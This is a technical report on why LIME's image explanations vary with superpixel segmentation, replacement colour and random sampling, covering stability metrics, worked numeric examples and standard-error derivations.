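# Why LIME's image explanations vary with the segments and the random samples, and whether the same holds for video

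## How LIME explains an image

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for both text and image classifiers. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador" or "acoustic guitar". InceptionV3, a Google network often used in work on LIME, has 23.9 million parameters, and nobody can tell from them why it produced a particular output. LIME ignores the parameters and treats the classifier as a black box, feeding it altered copies of the picture and recording the probabilities it returns.

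LIME gives each region of the picture a score for how much it raised or lowered the probability of a class. In one of the original examples, an Inception network gave a photograph a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The guitar was acoustic, but LIME highlighted the fretboard as supporting "electric guitar", which makes the mistake look reasonable.

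An explanation can also expose a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad one to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

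People who use LIME this way assume that the highlighted region reflects the classifier and not the particular run. That assumption is shaky, because running LIME again on the same picture, or dividing the picture into different regions, can produce different scores. Whether both effects carry over to video is still largely a matter of inference.

### From the image to the samples

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) gives the fullest mathematical account of LIME for images, and this report uses its notation. The picture is $\xi$, and the classifier's probability for the chosen class is $f$.

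LIME first cuts $\xi$ into $d$ segments, regions that it will hide or show as a unit. For images these are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. The default algorithm is Quickshift, which groups pixels by both colour and position. In Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments with standard photographs, Quickshift produced an average of about 60 superpixels per image of 89,401 pixels (299 by 299). This reduction makes the explanation readable, since no one can take in thousands of separate scores. It also limits what LIME can explain, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged at the outset. For example, if a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why.

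Next come the samples. For each one, LIME flips a fair coin for every segment and writes the results down as a vector $z_i$ of zeros and ones, so that $z_{i,j}=1$ means "show segment $j$ in sample $i$" and $z_{i,j}=0$ means "hide it". Hiding needs a replacement, because most image classifiers have no way to accept a picture with a hole in it. By default, LIME fills a hidden segment with that segment's own mean colour. If $\bar\xi$ is the picture with every segment filled in like this, then a pixel $u$ in segment $j$ of the altered copy $x_i$ has the value

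$$x_{i,u} = z_{i,j}\,\xi_u + (1-z_{i,j})\,\bar\xi_u .$$

The colour that replaces hidden segments can change both the classifier's prediction and LIME's scores. In *LIMEtree*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a photograph that InceptionV3 classified as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability, and divided it into 11 segments. When they hid everything except the most important segment behind mean colours, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it dropped to 9%, and "Siberian husky" became the top class at 59%. The segments' scores also changed, although Sokol and Flach reused the same on/off vectors. The top segment fell from 0.409 to 0.299, below the runner-up, which rose from 0.326 to 0.332. They also point out that a snowy segment filled with its own mean colour still looks like snow. Such a segment can therefore score near zero even if the classifier relies on snow.

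LIME then runs the classifier on each altered copy and records $y_i = f(x_i)$. In a parrot example from XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, hiding the superpixels over the bird's head lowers the probability from 0.833 to 0.648, while hiding less important regions changes it little or not at all. A typical sample hides dozens of segments at once, so LIME can't attribute a drop to any one of them directly and uses the regression to estimate each segment's contribution.

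### From the samples to the scores

Before fitting anything, LIME gives each sample a weight, so that copies close to the original count for more. The measure of closeness is the cosine distance $\delta_i$ between $z_i$ and the all-ones vector $\mathbf 1$, which stands for the unaltered picture:

$$\delta_i = 1-\frac{z_i\cdot\mathbf 1}{\|z_i\|\,\|\mathbf 1\|}, \qquad \text{sample weight}\quad \pi_i = e^{-\delta_i^2/(2\nu^2)} .$$

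The bandwidth $\nu$, 0.25 by default, sets how fast the weight falls with distance. If a sample hides $s$ of the $d$ segments, the dot product is $d-s$ and the two lengths are $\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt{d-s}$, so the distance is $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$. The weight therefore depends only on how many segments the sample hides. It is 0.98 when a tenth of the segments are hidden, 0.50 when half are, and 0.02 when nine tenths are.

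Samples that hide almost none or almost all of the segments are rare in practice. If each of 60 segments has an even chance of being hidden, about 97% of samples hide between 22 and 38 segments, with weights from 0.72 down to 0.29. The "local" in LIME's name can therefore mislead, because almost every sample is missing roughly half of the picture. The 2016 paper described a different scheme, in which the number of segments to draw is also chosen uniformly at random, which would produce lightly altered pictures far more often.

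The last computation is a weighted ridge regression, meaning a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\dots,\beta_d}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j z_{i,j}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}\beta_j^2 .$$

This linear model is the surrogate, a simple stand-in for the classifier in the neighbourhood of one picture. Its coefficient $\beta_j$ is the importance score of segment $j$. The surrogate's local fidelity is how closely it reproduces the classifier's outputs in that neighbourhood. The user normally sees only the picture with the five highest-scoring positive segments highlighted, without any numbers.

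The usual settings differ in several places from the original description:

| Setting | Default in the lime package | Ribeiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | Quickshift | Any standard superpixel algorithm |
| Visible segments | A fair coin for each segment | Uniform random number of draws |
| Replacement | Mean colour of the segment | Grey |
| Distance | Cosine, bandwidth 0.25 | L2 distance suggested for images |
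| Fit | Ridge regression, penalty 1 | Lasso to pick K segments, then least squares |
| Samples per image | 1,000 | No fixed number for images |
| Display | Top 5 positive segments | Top 10 in the guitar example |

The source code of the public lime package bears out the defaults that Garreau and Mardaoui report. Its file for images, lime_image.py, computes the weight as the square root of $e^{-\delta_i^2/\nu^2}$, which is the same function as the one above. A few details are worth knowing for anyone who wants to reproduce a result:

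- The first of the 1,000 samples is always the unaltered picture, so only 999 are random.
- Garreau and Mardaoui's formula puts the intercept $\beta_0$ under the penalty. The package relies on scikit-learn's ridge regression, which leaves it out, as in the formula here.
- A comment in the code describes the default replacement as the mean colour of the image, but the code itself computes a separate mean for each segment.
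- If a user requests six or fewer segments at the fitting stage, the package switches to a greedy selection procedure and fits only the segments it picks. Requesting five segments at the display stage has no such effect.

The basic design has lasted. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) still divides image LIME into segmentation, sampling and attribution.

### An example with three segments

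Suppose a photograph of a dog has three segments: the head, the body and the background. Each segment can be shown or hidden, so there are eight combinations, few enough to try them all. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights come from the default formula.

| Head | Body | Background | Probability of "dog" | Sample weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
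| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0003 |

Start by ignoring the weights and the penalty. Because the table contains every combination exactly once, the least-squares score of a segment is just the average probability with the segment visible minus the average with it hidden. For the head that is

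$$\frac{0.90+0.80+0.60+0.50}{4}-\frac{0.20+0.10+0.10+0.00}{4}=0.70-0.10=0.60 .$$

The same subtraction gives $0.50-0.30=0.20$ for the body and $0.45-0.35=0.10$ for the background. These scores agree with Garreau and Mardaoui's result for a very large bandwidth, where all the weights approach 1 and a segment's score becomes twice the difference between the average output with that segment visible and the overall average. For the head, this formula gives $2\times(0.70-0.40)=0.60$.

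Now put the weights back. The invented probabilities follow a simple rule: 0.5 for the head, 0.1 for the body, 0.1 for the background, and a bonus of 0.2 when head and body are both visible. A linear surrogate has no term for pairs, so it has to spread that bonus over the individual segments. With equal weights, half of the bonus goes to the head and half to the body. With the default weights, the samples that show both parts count for more, and solving the weighted equations gives about 0.77 of the bonus to each of the two and 0.01 to the background, with a lower intercept to compensate. The scores become

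$$\begin{aligned}
\text{head:}\quad & 0.5+0.2\times0.77\approx0.65,\\
\text{body:}\quad & 0.1+0.2\times0.77\approx0.25,\\
\text{background:}\quad & 0.1+0.2\times0.01\approx0.10 .
\end{aligned}$$

For the unaltered picture, this surrogate predicts 0.88, while the one fitted with equal weights predicts 0.85. The classifier itself gives 0.90, so the weighting improved the fit near the original, as intended.

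On these eight samples alone, a ridge penalty of 1 would more than halve every score. With 1,000 samples, where each combination appears about 125 times, it lowers each score by less than 0.01. Garreau and Mardaoui can leave the penalty out of their analysis because LIME normally uses many more samples than segments.

Real pictures contain much stronger interactions than this one. In the Eskimo dog photograph, the second most important segment had a score of about 0.33. Yet when Sokol and Flach added it to the top segment and kept everything else hidden, the probability rose only from 77% to 81%. A score averages a segment's effect over many half-hidden pictures, so it can be a poor guide to the effect in any one of them.

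### Where choice and chance enter

The three-segment example involved no randomness because the table listed every combination. With 60 segments there are $2^{60}$ combinations, more than a billion billion, so LIME samples 1,000 of them at random. Each run draws a different sample and fits a slightly different surrogate. The limit explanation is the set of scores LIME would return with infinitely many samples and fixed segments, and each run estimates it. In the example, the limit explanation is the weighted fit's 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10, ignoring the penalty. Sokol and Flach write that a fixed random seed "only provides an illusion of stability" because it makes a run repeatable without bringing it closer to the limit explanation.

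Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" and attributed this to the sample weights, but they gave no supporting measurement. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tests the claim by keeping the segments fixed and redrawing only the samples, with ten explanations for each of 100 images. The rankings of the ten strongest superpixels had a mean agreement of 0.889, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This is high, but not high enough to treat the ranking from a single run as settled.

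Segmentation happens before sampling, so taking more samples doesn't remove its effect. If the segmentation algorithm merges the head and body of the dog in the earlier example into one segment, the probabilities are 0.90 with everything visible, 0.80 with only the dog, 0.10 with only the background and 0.00 with neither. A linear surrogate fits these four numbers perfectly, whatever the proximity weights, and gives the dog 0.80 and the background 0.10. When the head and body were separate segments, their scores added up to 0.90. The classifier and the photograph are the same in both cases, and each set of scores correctly solves its own regression.

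The segmentation depends mostly on the user's choice of algorithm and settings, but also slightly on chance. According to the LIME package's documentation, the segmentation algorithm takes its own random seed, and the package draws a new one unless the user supplies it. Two runs without a fixed seed are therefore not guaranteed to produce the same segments, so anyone measuring the effect of the random samples alone has to fix that seed or reuse the segments from one run.

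## What it means for an explanation to be unstable

Papers on LIME use the word "instability" for several problems. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) groups small input changes, random sampling, repeated runs and changes to the classifier under one "stability issue". *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) calls a method stable if it returns the same explanation for the same input, and consistent if it returns similar explanations for similar inputs. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses "consistency" for agreement between repeated runs. A reader has to find out what each experiment varied before comparing figures from two papers.

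Run-to-run variation is one of three effects to distinguish in image explanations. It occurs when LIME explains the same prediction more than once with the same segments but different random samples. Zhao and colleagues give an example with InceptionV3 and a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog. Their machine could process about 100 samples in 20 seconds, and three runs with that many samples highlighted noticeably different segments. More samples reduce this variation.

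Segmentation dependence is the change in the explanation when LIME cuts the same image into different segments. Each set of segments has its own limit explanation.

Input sensitivity is the change that follows a small alteration of the picture itself, such as faint noise.

### Small changes in the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that an explanation of how a classifier behaves around an input should still hold a short distance away. If $E(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, their measure is the largest change in the scores relative to the change in the input, within a small radius $\epsilon$:

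$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|E(x)-E(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Adding noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset barely changed the classifier's probability but greatly changed LIME's scores. A search for the nearby inputs that would change each explanation most found large changes for every method tested, and the largest for LIME.

For LIME, this ratio can mix all three effects. Suppose two runs on the same image differ by 0.05. A neighbour at distance 0.01 then gives a ratio of around 5, and one at distance 0.001 gives around 50, even if the classifier ignores the alteration. Adding noise to the image can also move the superpixel borders. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) tested this in *LIMEcraft* on ten MNIST images. Under strong noise, explanations changed less when a person had outlined the digit than when an algorithm had segmented the whole image. The sample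 is small, but the result suggests that some of LIME's apparent sensitivity to the input comes from the segmentation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola asked whether an explanation should stay stable when the classifier itself is unstable, and answered that it depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a classifier may want to see everything that influences the output, including background noise, while someone trying to learn about the subject of the pictures needs the influences that persist from one input to the next. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) adds that a very small ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input is also a bad sign, because it means the explanation isn't responsive enough to the input.

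*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the ratio for C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, never exceeds the classifier's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the perturbations. The proof doesn't cover superpixels whose borders move with the noise, so image LIME has no such guarantee.

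### Measuring agreement between runs

If two runs use the same segments, the fifth score in one list refers to the same pixels as the fifth score in the other, and anyone can compare the lists entry by entry. Here is an invented pair for a picture with seven segments:

| Segment | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.04 | −0.02 |
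| F | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| G | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The top-k Jaccard index is the number of segments in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one. The top five are A, B, C, D and E in run 1, and A, B, C, F and G in run 2. They share three of seven segments, so the index is 3/7, or 0.43. With only seven segments in total, any two top-five lists must share at least three, so 0.43 is the lowest possible value. With 60 segments, two random top-five lists would usually share none. A Jaccard index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and the number of segments.

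Spearman correlation compares the complete rankings. If segment $j$ moves by $D_j$ places and there are $d$ segments,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j D_j^2}{d(d^2-1)} .$$

Four segments move by two places each, so $\rho = 1-96/336 = 0.71$. A value of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means a complete reversal.

Kendall's W extends the idea to any number of runs. Add up each segment's ranks over $m$ runs to get $R_j$, and let $\bar R$ be the average of these sums. Then

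$$W=\frac{12\sum_j (R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(d^3-d)} .$$

For the pair above, W is 0.86. The average Spearman correlation over all pairs of the $m$ runs equals $(mW-1)/(m-1)$. Unrelated rankings therefore give a W of about $1/m$, so a W of 0.5 for two runs indicates no more agreement than chance. *Inpainting Insights* reports a W of 0.889 for ten runs of LIME, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88.

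All these measures ignore the sizes of the scores. Zhao and colleagues note this about Kendall's W and add a measure of how much each segment's rank varies between runs, weighted by the segment's importance.

Rankings can also hide a change from "supports the prediction" to "counts against it". Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, in *SLICE*, introduced sign-flip entropy to capture this. If a segment's score is positive with probability $p_+$ and negative with probability $p_-$, its entropy is

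$$H=-p_+\log_2 p_+ - p_-\log_2 p_- .$$

This entropy is 0 for a segment that never changes sign, 0.47 for one that is positive in 18 runs out of 20, and 1 for an even split. In the invented pair, E and G change sign and the other five segments don't, so a simple count gives an average of 2/7, or 0.29. Bora and colleagues estimate the probabilities from a smoothed distribution of the scores, which allows for sign changes that didn't occur in the runs.

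For the order of the segments, they use rank-biased overlap. Let $A_k$ be the fraction of segments that the two top-k lists share. The measure averages $A_k$ over all depths, with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}p^{\,k-1}A_k .$$

They set $p$ to 0.2, which gives 80% of the weight to first place alone. The invented runs agree on the first three places, so they score almost exactly 1. Now swap the scores of A and B in run 2, so that A has 0.24 and B has 0.27:

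| Measure | Runs 1 and 2 | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Top-five Jaccard index | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Kendall's W | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Average sign-flip entropy (0 is best) | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A near-tie at the top reduced the rank-biased overlap by four fifths and left the Jaccard index unchanged. Both measures are valid, but quoting only one can make the same two runs look excellent or terrible.

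### When the segments differ

None of these comparisons works directly once the segments change. If one explanation has 40 segments and the other has 60, the score for segment five refers to a different part of the picture in each. Tests of input sensitivity have the same problem unless the researcher keeps the original segments for the altered picture.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing pixels. They give each pixel the score of its segment, which turns each explanation into a map the size of the picture. They can then compare the maps using Spearman correlation over pixels, Euclidean distance, or the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical maps.

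Comparing explanations pixel by pixel can mislead, because LIME scores whole segments and a pixel's score therefore depends on how the image is divided. Suppose a patch of fur adds 0.4 to the probability, with the evidence spread evenly over it. If the patch is one segment, each of its pixels gets a score of 0.4. If it is split into two equal segments, each pixel gets 0.2, although the classifier and the patch's total contribution haven't changed. Dividing each score by the area of its segment removes this discrepancy, but it also makes small segments stand out. Large segments still have more influence on the comparison because they contain more pixels.

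### Local fidelity, deletion and insertion

Two explanations can agree with each other and both misdescribe the classifier. The usual measure of local fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for sample $i$ and $\bar y$ is the weighted average output. In the earlier example with head, body and background, the equally weighted surrogate misses all eight probabilities by 0.05, and $R^2$ is 0.98.

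Merging the head and body raises $R^2$ to 1. Treating the whole picture as a single segment would also give 1, but it would explain nothing. A higher $R^2$ under a new segmentation may therefore mean only that the fitting problem has become easier.

$R^2$ is also inflated when there are few samples. An ordinary least-squares fit of 60 scores to 100 samples of pure noise would have an $R^2$ of about 0.6 on average, compared with 0.06 for 1,000 samples. Computing $R^2$ on samples not used in the fit avoids this.

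The deletion and insertion tests check the ranking instead. The deletion test hides the segments one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the probability after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these probabilities, and lower is better. The insertion test starts with every segment hidden and restores them in the same order, so higher is better.

In the dog example, deleting the segments in the order head, body, background gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00, with an area under the curve of 0.25 if each step counts equally. Inserting them in the same order gives 0.00, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, with an area of 0.58. An explanation that ranked the segments in the reverse order would get 0.58 for deletion and 0.25 for insertion.

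Like LIME, the insertion and deletion tests need a replacement for hidden segments, so they can miss what LIME misses. For example, a patch of snow filled with its mean colour may still look like snow. A deletion test with the same replacement will then show that hiding the patch makes no difference, which will seem to confirm LIME's low score. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, note that the two tests rank explanations inconsistently when the type of replacement changes. They prefer the insertion area minus the deletion area, which earlier work found more reliable.

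An explanation can be checked more reliably when the cause of the classifier's answer has been planted. Zhao and colleagues used classifiers with a backdoor, which makes a trigger pattern force a particular wrong answer, and measured how much the highlighted area overlapped the trigger.

### Stable but wrong

A method that scored every segment by its closeness to the centre of the picture would get perfect stability scores without ever running the classifier. Its Jaccard index, Spearman correlation and Kendall's W would all be 1, and its sign-flip entropy would be 0. Its highlights would even look sensible on photographs with the main object in the middle.

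Fixing the random seed can make a wrong explanation repeatable. *Green LIME* (2025) describes LIME's results as different on every run unless the user sets a seed, and Sokol and Flach list a fixed seed as one way to control the sampling. Suppose a segment's score in the limit explanation is 0.02, and scores from single runs are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.03. About a quarter of seeds will then give the segment a negative score. Anyone who fixes one of those seeds will get the same wrong sign on every run, with perfect agreement on every measure above.

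Fixing the seed lets other people reproduce a figure, and it lets a researcher change the replacement while keeping the same on/off vectors. But measuring run-to-run stability requires varying the seed. Sokol and Flach set the right standard when they write that, ideally, explanations would be "imperceptibly different regardless of the data sample".

In real methods too, the most stable explanation is not always the most correct. *Inpainting Insights* compares default LIME with two versions that fill hidden segments with generated content, LIME-G and LILI. LIME was the most stable, with a Kendall's W of 0.889 against 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. But in a picture that the classifier labelled "band-aid", only LILI ranked the band-aid first. The researchers chose that picture to illustrate their method, so it is weak evidence of average performance, but LILI also did better on their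 measure of explanation quality across 100 images.

An unstable method can also be accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested explanations of simple, transparent classifiers. LIME appeared to be the least robust method in those tests, but also the most accurate on two of the measures.

### How much LIME's maps change

In *SAM*, an early large study of how explanations depend on their settings, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small pixel changes. For LIME, they cut each image into 50 superpixels and compared the map from one random seed with the maps from four others. They also scored each map on insertion, deletion and localization error (how badly the map locates the main object).

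| Classifier | SSIM between seeds | Insertion | Deletion | Localization error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.59 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.72 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.16 |
| Robust GoogLeNet | 0.71 | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.67 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.33 ± 0.14 |

The figures after ± are average standard deviations across seeds for a single image. For ResNet-50, a new seed changed the map considerably and the localization error by about half its mean, but hardly affected the insertion score. A third comparison, of the edges in the maps, showed high agreement. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the superpixel borders, which are the same in every map regardless of the superpixels' scores.

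In their experiments, changing the number of superpixels made the insertion score vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did. That ratio describes averages over the whole dataset. The effects of a seed are largely random from image to image and cancel out, while a new number of superpixels can shift many images in the same direction. If the seed effects are independent, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks the seed's single-image spread of 0.043 to about 0.001. Multiplying by 130.5 gives a spread of roughly 0.14 for the number of superpixels, about three times the seed's effect on a single image. For someone looking at one explanation, the number of superpixels still matters more, but by far less than a factor of 130.

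Later work by Pihlgren and Främling supports this. They tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 ImageNet images. With LIME's formula and one score per segment, replacing a square grid with superpixels raised the difference between insertion and deletion from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points. With superpixels, the difference stayed between 17.1 and 18.0 points whether they used LIME's formula or one of three alternatives.

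The number of samples mattered even more. With random sampling, LIME's formula scored 6.8 points with 50 samples, 24.1 with 400 and 25.8 with several thousand. The low score with 50 samples makes sense because the surrogate for a picture with 49 segments has 50 unknowns, counting the intercept, so 50 samples are just enough for it to reproduce every output exactly, including noise.

### Which changes matter to a user

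In the invented pair of runs, a user of LIME's default display would see F and G replace D and E, although none of the four scores above 0.05 in either run. Both runs attribute the prediction mainly to A and B, so the change is harmless for most purposes.

A change of sign in a strong segment is much more serious. If the snow behind a wolf scores 0.30 in one run and −0.10 in the next, the user gets opposite answers about whether the classifier relies on it. Bora and colleagues show this happening with a cat photograph, where some of LIME's five strongest positive superpixels turn negative in another run.

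A change in the top segment matters when it changes the apparent reason for the prediction. Swapping A and B does this if A is the dog and B is the snow, even when their scores are as close as 0.27 and 0.24, but not if they are two halves of the dog's face. Showing the spread of each score over several runs would show that the order is uncertain.

Low-ranked segments can also matter if the user is asking about one of them. Someone looking for a shortcut, such as the identification codes in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, needs a reliable score for one small region, and high average agreement over the other segments doesn't guarantee that.

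## Why random samples make the scores vary

One run of LIME estimates each segment's score in the limit explanation. The size of the error depends mainly on how many samples LIME draws and how badly a linear surrogate fits the classifier. With the default 1,000 samples and about 60 segments, the error is small compared with a dominant segment's score but can be as large as the average score.

### The limit explanation

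Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's scores settle down as the number of samples grows. For a given classifier, picture, segmentation, replacement and bandwidth, there is one fixed list of scores, $\beta^f$, and a run with enough samples will almost certainly land close to it. They also worked out what the list contains. Without the ridge penalty, the limit score of segment $j$ is

$$\beta^f_j = A\,\mathbb E[\pi f(x)] + B\,\mathbb E[\pi z_j f(x)] + C\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb E[\pi z_k f(x)] .$$

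Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over all possible on/off vectors, $\pi$ is the sample weight, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants that depend only on the bandwidth and the number of segments. Explanations are therefore additive, so if a classifier averages the outputs of five networks, its limit explanation is the average of the five networks' limit explanations.

The formula becomes much simpler when the bandwidth is very large. All the weights then approach 1, and the three constants approach −2, 4 and 0. Since a fair coin shows segment $j$ half the time, $\mathbb E[z_j f(x)]$ is half the mean output with that segment shown, and so

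$$\beta_j = 4\,\mathbb E[z_j f(x)]-2\,\mathbb E[f(x)] = 2\big(\mathbb E[f(x)\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb E[f(x)]\big).$$

This is the same subtraction as in the three-segment example, because the overall mean is halfway between the mean with the segment shown and the mean with it hidden.

### A guarantee that asks for 10⁴⁹ samples

The theorem also gives a number of samples that is enough. Suppose the classifier's output never exceeds 1, as with a probability, and call the error of a run the Euclidean length of the whole list of differences between its coefficients and the limit. The error stays below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$ if

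$$n \ \ge\ \max\!\left(2^{15}d^4e^{2/\nu^2},\ \frac{2^{21}d^7e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

At the default bandwidth of 0.25, the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$ is $e^{64}$, or about $6\times10^{27}$. For 60 segments, an error of 0.1 and a 95% guarantee, the bound is roughly $3\times10^{49}$ samples. There are only about $10^{18}$ ways to choose which of the 60 segments to hide, so trying each one once would take far fewer samples and would give the limit explanation exactly.

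The number is so large because the proof has to cover the worst case at every step. Fitting the surrogate means inverting a matrix of weighted averages, and the inverse amplifies any sampling error in those averages. The proof calculates an upper limit on this amplification from the smallest weight a sample can have, which is that of a picture with everything hidden ($e^{-8}$, or 0.0003). With 60 segments, the limit is about four billion, and the bound includes it raised to the fourth power. The weights of actual samples are mostly near a half, which makes the true amplification only about 130.

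Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their control over the error is poor when there are many segments or the bandwidth is small. The theorem establishes that a limit exists, but deciding how many samples to draw requires a different calculation.

### The standard error of a score

With equal weights, a segment's score is close to the difference between two averages, one over the roughly $n/2$ samples that show the segment and one over the $n/2$ that hide it. Let $s$ be the typical size (root mean square) of the gap between the classifier's output and the best linear surrogate's prediction. Each average then has a variance of about $s^2/(n/2)$. Adding the two gives $4s^2/n$, so

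$$\text{standard error of a score}\ \approx\ \frac{2s}{\sqrt n}.$$

This formula includes only the part that the surrogate can't fit, because the regression already accounts for the other segments' separate effects. Garreau and Mardaoui's matrix gives the same result, because the entries of its inverse that govern the scores' variances approach 4 as the bandwidth grows.

Interactions between segments make the scores noisy, even though an image classifier normally gives the same output for the same picture. If every segment added a fixed amount to the probability, $s$ would be zero, and any two runs with enough samples would agree exactly, apart from a small effect of the penalty. In the dog example, the bonus for having head and body visible together leaves the equally weighted surrogate wrong by 0.05 on every combination. A run with 1,000 samples would therefore have a standard error of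 about 0.003, which is negligible beside a score of 0.60.

Real photographs have many more interactions. Take $s=0.2$, with 1,000 samples:

$$\frac{2\times0.2}{\sqrt{1000}}\approx0.013 .$$

A standard error of 0.013 matters more for small scores than for large ones. If the surrogate rises from 0 with everything hidden to 0.9 with everything shown, its 60 scores add up to 0.9 and average 0.015, barely more than the standard error. A dominant segment with a limit score of 0.30 will vary little relative to its size, scoring between about 0.275 and 0.325 in 95% of runs. An average segment will get a negative score in about 12% of runs, and two segments whose limit scores differ by 0.02 will swap order in about 13%.

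This fits the pattern in real explanations, where the top-ranked segments tend to keep their positions while those below them change order. If ranks behave roughly like scores, the average correlation of 0.88 in *Inpainting Insights* means the limit scores of the ten strongest superpixels spread about 2.7 times as widely as the sampling noise.

The default sample weights hardly change the calculation. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, $(\sum\pi_i)^2/\sum\pi_i^2$, which for 60 segments is about 960 out of 1,000. This raises the standard error by 2%. Ribeiro and colleagues credited the weights with making LIME robust to sampling noise, but for a given $s$ the weights increase the noise very slightly.

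A user can estimate $s$ from a single run. The LIME package returns the surrogate's $R^2$ with each explanation, and $s$ is approximately the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs times $\sqrt{1-R^2}$. Outputs with a standard deviation of 0.25 and an $R^2$ of 0.36 give $s=0.2$. Even without these values, the standard error can't be much above 0.032 with 1,000 samples and far fewer segments, because the standard deviation of a probability can't exceed 0.5.

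Halving the error takes four times as many samples. In the example, reducing it from 0.013 to 0.005 takes 6,400 samples. For the target used above, an error of 0.1 over the whole list in 95% of runs, the same approximation suggests about 2,000 samples instead of the theorem's $3\times10^{49}$, though without the theorem's guarantee.

### Too few samples for the number of segments

The formula $2s/\sqrt n$ is too optimistic when there are not many more samples than segments. A surrogate for 60 segments has 61 unknowns, counting the intercept, and fitting each unknown uses up roughly one sample's worth of information. A standard approximation from regression theory replaces $n$ by $n-d-2$. With $s=0.2$ and no penalty:

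| Samples | Simple formula | With the correction for 60 segments |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.048 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| 150 | 0.033 | 0.043 |
| 400 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

With exactly 61 samples for 60 segments, the scores are worthless because the fit forces the effects of all interactions between segments into the scores. This happened in Pihlgren and Främling's test with 50 samples for 49 segments. With fewer than 61 samples, infinitely many sets of scores fit perfectly.

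In practice the ridge penalty prevents the scores from exploding by pulling them towards zero. How hard it pulls depends on how much the samples have to set against it. For each score, that amount is about $n$ times the average weight (0.5) times the variance of a fair coin (0.25), or $n/8$. The default penalty is 1, so when $n$ is well above $d$, it multiplies each score by about

$$\frac{n/8}{n/8+1}=\frac{n}{n+8}.$$

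A score loses less than 1% of its size with 1,000 samples. With 100, it loses about 7%, and more in directions that the samples happen to cover poorly.

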